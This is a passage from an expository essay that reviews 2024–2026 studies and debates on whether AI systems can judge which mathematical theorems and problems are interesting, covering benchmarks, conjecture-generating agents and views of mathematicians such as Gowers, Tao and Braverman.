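Combining the features with the language model works best, so the two must capture partly different information. When the language model was also given the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better than them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that courses and surveys treat as landmarks.

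These scores are less impressive than they look, because there are about 73 other theorems for every one marked as a main result. At an AUROC of 0.783, roughly 16 of those 73 would rank above the main result.

One shared set of weights worked almost as well as weights fitted separately to each of the three kinds of choice. On main results, the shared weights scored 0.758 and the separately fitted weights scored 0.783. Chance is 0.5, so the shared weights kept 0.258/0.283, or 91 percent, of the improvement over chance. The figures for named theorems and curated lists were 98 and 99 percent. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields. The percentages cover only what the features can predict and leave out any differences in taste that the features miss, so they don't show that mathematicians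 agree 91 to 99 percent of the time about what is interesting.

Being singled out is also only a proxy for interest. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. A famous author's result may get a name sooner than an equally good one by someone obscure, and an interesting result can go unnoticed in a little-read paper. Gangloff acknowledges this but argues that recorded choices are still better evidence than a small survey.

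A more serious difficulty for machine-made conjectures is that Mathlib contains only theorems somebody thought worth stating and formalising, so the dullest statements are already gone. A program that invents its own statements has to filter those out itself. As a step towards this harder task, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases and weaker versions. Some features revealed the real theorem, because the text of a file leads up to the theorem its author kept. Without those features, the method put the real theorem first in 33 percent of groups, against 21 percent for guessing, and that small advantage did not carry over to new types of variant. On a slightly different set, the language model scored 45 percent, against 26 percent for guessing.

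Picking out a file's main definitions was even harder. The features scored 0.609 and the language model 0.549. The best predictor, at 0.677, was how much later results used a definition, which nobody can know when introducing it. New research directions often begin with a new concept, so these low scores are in the area where taste would be most valuable.

The closest thing to a test of foresight used 4,244 research papers, and the task was to predict which of a paper's results later papers would cite. The features and the language model, Qwen2.5-32B, together scored only 0.601. That model dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

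### Learning a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested whether a program can learn what to pursue while it builds a small theory. Their environment, FERMAT, starts from a few definitions and builds concepts and conjectures much as HR did. HR's measures of interest were fixed, but here a method called EvoAbstract evolves them. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes short scoring programs, and each one guides a series of brief runs in FERMAT. A scoring program earns a point whenever a run produces one of 180 listed concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook. The search works like FunSearch, except that EvoAbstract also saves useful pieces of the best programs' code for reuse.

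In runs that started from basic arithmetic, random choices found an average of 4.4 items on the list. The best of HR's measures, which favours concepts built in few steps, found 8.6. EvoAbstract found 24.0, and its runs reached powers and prime numbers. FunSearch without the saved code found 22.4 and beat EvoAbstract from both of the other starting points, so most of the gain came from evolving the measure.

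This experiment was better controlled than those with AM, because the learned and fixed measures worked with the same construction rules. But the textbook list used to score the final programs had also guided their evolution, and a good concept missing from the list would not have counted. The result therefore shows that a program can fit a measure to one textbook's selection of material, but not whether the measure would work elsewhere. The runs also found few of the conjectures on the list, and one of the best measures overrated the concept "equals", which filled the theory with redundant statements.

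### Posing new problems

Mishra and colleagues ran a pilot in which three language models wrote 90 competition problems. The team removed the invalid ones by hand, and 30 new participants rated problems from the rest without knowing their source. The three models' average ratings were between 59 and 63 out of 100. The participants rated no human-written problems, so we can't tell from these ratings whether a person would have done better.

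The ratings were also an unreliable sign of quality. One problem asks the reader to solve two pairs of linear equations for d and i and then find the remainder when d is divided by i. Participants gave it 75, the second-highest rating in its batch. As printed, the first pair of equations gives d = 11.4, so the question hardly makes sense. The models were also poor judges of the machine-written problems, which a system that filters its own ideas would need to judge well. Even the best model's ratings of these problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, and models that had agreed well with people on the human-written problems had no clear advantage.

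In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) tried to generate research-level problems with an AI agent. The agent pairs a generator with an evaluator, both from the GPT-5 family, and the generator revises each problem until the evaluator accepts it. The instructions describe a good problem as one that shows foresight, connects different fields and is simple to state. Chen and Jiang supplied 200 topics in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and asked for five problems on each. They report 665 problems and do not explain why there are fewer than 1,000.

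Chen and Jiang write that "human verification" found many of the problems to be unknown to experts and of research value. They do not name the checkers, state the criteria or say how many problems passed. Their standard for the two problems they print is that, as far as they know, nobody has studied them.

The first of the two problems is about exotic spheres, which have the same overall shape as an ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. By a classical theorem, a complete space with no negative curvature contains a compact core called its soul. One part of the problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the soul of a larger space of this kind and, if so, how few extra dimensions are needed. The answer is yes, with one extra dimension. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer constructed an exotic sphere with no negative curvature, and the product of that sphere with a line has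 the sphere as its soul. The broader question of which exotic spheres allow this, and in which dimensions, is harder, but a careful check by specialists should have caught the easy part. Chen and Jiang themselves call the problems "not so exciting" and say that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, compared their own agent with a second one. Their agent started from a published "seed" paper, followed its citations in both directions and built a Theorem Evolution Graph. Each node is a theorem, and each link describes what changed from one theorem to the next, such as a weaker assumption or a wider setting. The agent then proposed a next step. The second agent had the same model (Claude Opus 5.5), tools and budget, but no prescribed method. Each agent wrote one conjecture for each of 30 seed papers.

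One seed paper concerned Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or equal numbers from both. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as winning or losing, the losing positions eventually return to their old pattern, shifted by whole numbers. Both agents tried to extend this result to a family of related games and found in simulations that whole-number shifts failed. The unconstrained agent returned to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The graph-building agent traced citations to a 2009 paper in which a fractional shift appears, and conjectured a formula that covers both results. This resembles how mathematicians extend each other's work, although the seed paper had already set the direction.

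Three language models judged each pair of conjectures twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a changed answer counted as a tie. They preferred the graph method's conjecture in 50 cases and the other in 29, with 11 ties, so the graph method won 63 percent of the untied comparisons. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.02) if the judgments were independent, but all three models judged the same 30 pairs. Counted by paper, the preference is still 63 percent, but p rises to 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance.

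A mathematician who had written 12 of the seed papers also compared the conjectures for those papers, without knowing which method had produced each one. The mathematician preferred the graph method's conjectures for 8 of the 12 papers. Random choices would favor the graph method on at least 8 papers about 19 percent of the time, so this result adds only a little support.

The language-model judges rated the graph method's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful than the unconstrained agent's, but on plausibility they preferred the unconstrained agent's 84 times to 39. A conjecture is easier to make bold if it need not be true, and nobody has yet proved any of these. The experiment also compared the two AI methods only with each other, not with mathematicians working from the same papers, so even a decisive win for either would not have shown that it poses questions as well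 as people do.

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a human standard by comparing an agent's results with theorems that mathematicians had published. For each of 20 recent papers, the agent received material from seven earlier papers and tried to reconstruct the paper's theorem, which was hidden from it. It averaged 69 points out of 100 for closeness to the published theorem, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. But the team used the hidden paper to define each task, so they had already done much of the work of choosing the question.

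In a second test, Long and colleagues gave 100 of the agent's new conjectures to an automated prover for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The team attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to flaws such as missing assumptions. These results are evidence that most of the statements were precise and not trivial, but only weak evidence that they were interesting, since a question can be precise and difficult without anyone caring about it.

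AI laboratories may be planning similar tests. In October 2026 the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay claiming that the laboratories were working to show early signs of "research taste" in mathematics. According to the essay, OpenAI planned to give an internal model called "Bel" one problem from a mathematician's area and show that it could find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme. This is a second-hand account of a plan, and no published test seems to have followed by early December. Even a successful test would start from a direction that a mathematician had chosen, and it would not show that the model could judge which few problems were worth the effort.

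None of these studies measured whether mathematicians later take up machine-posed questions as often as human-posed ones. PatternMiner's conjectures and those from the Theorem Evolution Graphs date from November 2026, so people have had almost no time to work on them. A baseline for human-posed questions is also missing. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, reports that existing data cannot reliably show how much interest mathematicians have taken in those conjectures.

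## What mathematicians, philosophers and AI lab leaders argue

Few measurements of machines' mathematical taste are available, so the dispute over it rests mostly on argument. In a comment on Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI that year, wrote that nobody should confidently rule out machines reasoning like mathematicians within a decade. Only once they did, he argued, would "meat-based theorem provers" have to fall back on saying that the machines lacked taste. At a July 2026 panel, published as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz reported hearing colleagues say that machines lack taste. He thought this would remain true only in the short term.

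### Whether taste can be trained

A model can practise proving theorems because the proof checker Lean can check whether each attempt is correct. No such tool can check whether a theorem is interesting, and people don't rate theorems on a numerical scale. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the panel that AI improves at anything people can score or illustrate with enough examples, but that taste can't be mechanised. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University added that people value the same result differently, and that he had dismissed results he later saw were breakthroughs.

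Still, a model can learn about taste from the agreement among mathematicians that shows up in textbooks, theorem names and citations. Vakil remarked that two mathematicians from different school systems can hear a new theorem and both find it amazing. Gangloff's shared weights captured part of this agreement. Eric Lehman, commenting on Woit's post in 2022, suggested that a system that had read far more mathematics than any person might be better than people at recognising useful mathematics before anyone had found a use for it.

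These traces can take a very long time to appear. Kontorovich's example was the question of whether Euclid's parallel postulate follows from his other axioms. It looked esoteric, but the work that grew out of it led to general relativity some 2,000 years later. The traces also come mainly from successes. Timothy Gowers, a combinatorialist with a Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026) that models learn mostly from tidied-up proofs, which hide the directions their discoverers tried and abandoned.

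Gowers is trying to fill that gap with a database of "motivated proofs", which explain how someone might have thought of each step. The AI for Math Fund, which pays for datasets and software tools, supports the work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* presents the database as better training material than pairs of theorems and proofs alone. It should help models choose the next step in a proof, but it is less clear that it would help them choose which theorem to prove.

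Terence Tao's recent writing suggests a different problem with learning from traces. In a February 2024 interview with Quanta Magazine, *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, he speculated that there is "some platonic good mathematics out there", which people with different values reach by different routes. If so, a model would at least have a stable target. By August 2026 he was more concerned with how mathematicians' targets go wrong. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) lists several goals of the field, including solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one has usually brought progress on the others, since solving a hard problem often produced a new technique, which students learned and textbooks later covered. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a proxy for their other goals.

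Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Tao expects AI to trigger this effect because generative models are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it measures, and because AI companies have a financial incentive to chase results they can advertise. He divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages much more than the last two, so proofs pile up faster than people can digest them, a situation he calls proof abundance. Publishing, prizes and hiring are all based on the assumption that proofs are scarce. Tao would give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it, and would publish a result only if its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on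 it.

The essay leaves theory-building for a separate analysis and says little about who should choose the problems. But Goodhart's law also applies to learned taste. A model rewarded for predicting citations or how much space textbooks give a result may find statements that only look important, just as one of the measures that Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved overrated "equals".

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems had served as landmarks, because a solution was a sure sign of new insight that others would then study for years. Mass-producing true-or-false verdicts, they warned, could destroy fertile ground. (Gowers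 explained on his blog six days later why he had not signed.)

The medallists worry that mathematicians could get less practice at forming new questions, a skill they learned through the same training that once produced answers. They do not argue that AI is unable to ask good questions. Cohn (2026) gives a reason to take this worry seriously in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If that is right, mathematicians who stop proving things may also get worse at choosing what to ask, even if nobody has automated that choice.

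### Whether good provers must have taste

Gowers has long doubted that machines could take over proving theorems while people kept choosing what to prove. In a 2000 essay, *Rough Structure and Classification*, he forecast that computers would overtake humans at finding proofs within the century, and he hoped to help by studying how people find them. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) described a program meant to closely mirror human mathematical thinking, and in April 2022 he launched a larger project with *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*. Its central question was how people find long proofs with so little backtracking. Each step allows many next steps, so there are soon too many possibilities to search, yet mathematicians somehow ignore nearly all of them. Gowers wanted programs that did the same. At the time he listed reasoning among the weaknesses of machine learning, though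 he allowed that this might change.

Later that year Gowers lectured on what makes mathematics interesting. According to the Fields Institute's abstract for the lecture, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, proving statements and knowing which are worth proving go "so closely hand in hand" that a program without the second skill would be extremely limited in the first. For example, a long proof requires choosing intermediate statements. He also argued that interest depends partly on objective features of how a statement fits into the rest of mathematics, so computers could learn to recognise it.

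If Gowers was right, today's provers must already have some taste, but he has since raised another possibility. In May 2026, in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, he reported a "fairly large" upward revision of his view of language models after one produced PhD-level research in about an hour. His August post came days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned the number of points needed to guarantee a single-coloured triangle when every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. OpenAI's model showed that this number grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime, but he noticed that nearly all the most famous AI solutions were counterexamples or examples, rather than proofs that something always holds.

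He doubted that models have a special affinity for statements of the form "there exists". Vinogradov's theorem has that form (there exists a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes), but nobody would call it an example. He thought the better explanation was how models search. They know a great deal and work fast, so they can try many fairly standard ideas until one succeeds. That suits some ways of finding an example, such as testing familiar objects or picking one at random. It is less suited to repeatedly diagnosing what is wrong with a guess and improving it, which requires a sense of whether one is getting closer.

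Gowers calls that sense a "nose", and his impression was that ChatGPT did not quite have it yet. Its replies often included a claim to have reduced an open problem to a narrower question, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress. He thought greater scale might not fix this, because the training texts omit dead ends and because a system that can explore many bad paths has little need to learn to avoid them. He suggested penalising dead ends during training as one remedy. He nevertheless expected models to overcome the problem, probably quite soon.

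The pattern Gowers noticed in August did not last. Braverman (2026) observes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that AI had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis by 4 December. Because that theorem covers every member of an infinite family of functions, it is now much harder to maintain that models only do well when they can get lucky with an example. But Gowers's own test was stricter. He wanted to see a method that was new and surprising yet looked natural in hindsight, like the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which far surpassed the previous bounds and prompted a flurry of further work.

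A model that is good at picking useful intermediate statements in proofs might still choose poor problems to work on. It soon gets confirmation that a statement was useful, because the proof goes through, but it gets no such confirmation that a problem was worthwhile. The two skills may be related, however. Will Sawin, another commenter on Woit's post, pointed out that making sense of one sentence in a paper can take the same loop of conjecturing, testing and reformulating as a research programme that lasts decades. Practice on small choices could therefore plausibly help with large ones, but the controlled tests so far have not shown it.

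### Whether a community has to confer interest

Another argument is that machines, however capable, should not decide what is interesting. The number theorist Michael Harris has criticised the mechanisation of mathematics for years in his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*. He objects that promoters of mechanisation treat mathematics as an industry for producing theorems, when mathematicians work out its purpose among themselves. In *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, he wondered what civil disobedience could look like "in a world governed by Silicon Valley-style disruption".

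That symposium took its theme from an essay by the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh. In it, he imagined a machine, ℵ(0), that teaches itself school and college mathematics, works through the exercises in a series of graduate textbooks, and is available for anyone to download the next morning. He asked what would happen over the following decade. According to the Fields Institute abstract, he agreed with Gowers that how interesting a statement is depends partly on how it fits into existing mathematics, and he did not think interest was arbitrary. He told the Quanta Magazine panel in July 2026 that he saw no reason why a machine could not produce something he found interesting. He saw little sense in asking whether machines can do what mathematicians currently value, because he expected the use of machines to change those values quickly. He hoped people would come to value human understanding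 more.

If he is right, a benchmark built from past choices may go out of date, because a model could match mathematicians' taste in 2020 perfectly and still misjudge what they want once proofs are easy to produce.

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the strongest form of this argument in his essay of 4 December. People can use AI to explore and evaluate, he wrote, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*", and he called the point categorical. He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance is the value people give them. Critics accuse mathematicians of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Braverman replies that revising the standard is part of their job, just as appraisers would value gold less if someone learned to make it from base metals.

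Braverman's claim is true by definition if "what matters to us" means what we ourselves judge to matter, because then no outsider, human or machine, can settle it. Erdős could not decide what mattered to his colleagues. He posed problems, and they chose which to work on. A machine could do the same, and if people spent years on its problems, it would have set a research direction in every sense that Erdős did. Braverman does not deny this. He writes that mathematicians are not in a contest to stay ahead of AI, even at proposing good questions. His argument is about who has the authority to decide what matters, and it is compatible with a machine posing better questions than anyone alive.

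The alchemy comparison also applies to questions. If proofs lose value because machines can produce them easily, good conjectures could too. The testable part of Braverman's argument is his claim that a community is a credible judge only while many of its members do mathematics themselves.

Official statements sometimes don't distinguish the authority to choose research questions from the ability to choose them well. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, a report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences that Tao publicised in October 2026, says that human expertise in identifying promising questions will remain essential. That is a forecast about ability and could turn out false. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more careful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They expect that people will still be needed to formulate and rank questions, but concede that AI may eventually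 do this better. They base their argument on the aim of expanding human knowledge, which people would have to share in however good the machines became.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a computer can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. Until recently nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and they call the result an answer rather than a solution. A conjecture can fall short in the same way. For example, the HypothesiX conjecture about twin primes was precise enough to refute, but it came with no idea of why the bound should hold or what a proof would explain.

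In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), Kasirzadeh, who works at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two pictures of progress. In the "checklist" picture, mathematics advances by settling major problems that people have already listed. In the "generative encounter" picture, it is open-ended, and what counts as progress depends partly on human purposes that are themselves under negotiation. AI's best-known successes were on problems people had already listed, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could write a good list itself.

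### Whether models only recombine

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a 2023 interview why language models had memorised so much of human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would have noticed such a connection. Models have since settled famous open problems, so the question is out of date in mathematics, but a narrower doubt has replaced it. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorts the AI results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Gowers had heard similar assessments from experts, who were amazed at first but then decided that a specialist with the right small hint could have found the solution fairly easily.

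Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, stated the doubt more generally in 2026. He argued that a language model can reason well from the premises it has, but science sometimes needs a leap to new premises that do not follow from the old ones. The standard example is Einstein's route to general relativity. In mathematics, the equivalent would be a new definition or a new kind of object, which is where there is the least evidence for AI's ability. Kontorovich mentioned an extreme test, which he credited to the number theorist Peter Sarnak. An AI would be given the rules of logic but no library of human mathematics, to see whether it ever arrives at Fermat's Last Theorem. No individual person would pass this test either, since getting there took a whole culture many centuries. A better test of taste would be to give the AI no target and see what it chose to study.

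The recombination argument also assumes that new research directions need wholly new ingredients, which the 2026 counterexample to Erdős's distance conjecture suggests is untrue. The counterexample combined known techniques, and Kontorovich thought the most interesting thing about it was the human work it prompted on sums and products. The model did not choose that second problem, but its result led people to it.

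Several people close to the subject have changed their minds, mainly about AI's ability to prove theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, wrote in December 2024 that a reported score of 25 percent on a set of very hard problems had shocked him, because he had thought AI was roughly at undergraduate level. He also cautioned that those problems asked for numbers, whereas research is about proofs and ideas. Buzzard was then leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. By October 2026, an AI system had completed a formalisation of Andrew Wiles's proof, according to Kasirzadeh. That month, Jeremy Avigad, another mathematician close to Lean, wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* that the mood among colleagues online was "generally positive and encouraging", although all of them expected their daily work to change. According to the survey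 *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August 2026 he said that it surpassed him on some tasks.

In November 2026, Patel announced a change of mind and predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress is good evidence that models will keep getting better at tasks with a clear measure of success. It is weaker evidence that they will get better at choosing problems, where even experts who have revised their views have mostly not claimed to see a similar jump.

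AI companies' forecasts should be discounted somewhat. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) notes that chief executives and employees of AI start-ups are heavily over-represented among those proclaiming the end of human mathematics, and Tao warns that only successes get announced. Still, some lab leaders have set standards that their own systems did not meet. In 2025 interviews, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis asked whether an AI could come up with a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. He considered this harder than solving such a problem and thought no system could do it yet. But he gave roughly even odds of human-level general AI by 2030, which in his view would include this ability.

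His test is the right kind because an AI could not pass it by solving the Riemann hypothesis. But judging the results would be slow. Judges in 1859 might well have overlooked the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated that year in a short paper on counting primes. He called it very likely, but set aside the search for a proof after a few attempts because he did not need one for his purpose.

The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work that can be tested sooner. Its expMath programme, announced in 2025, pays teams to build an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. Much of the work involves breaking hard problems into lemmas (the smaller results used to build a proof) and translating between ordinary mathematical writing and formal code.
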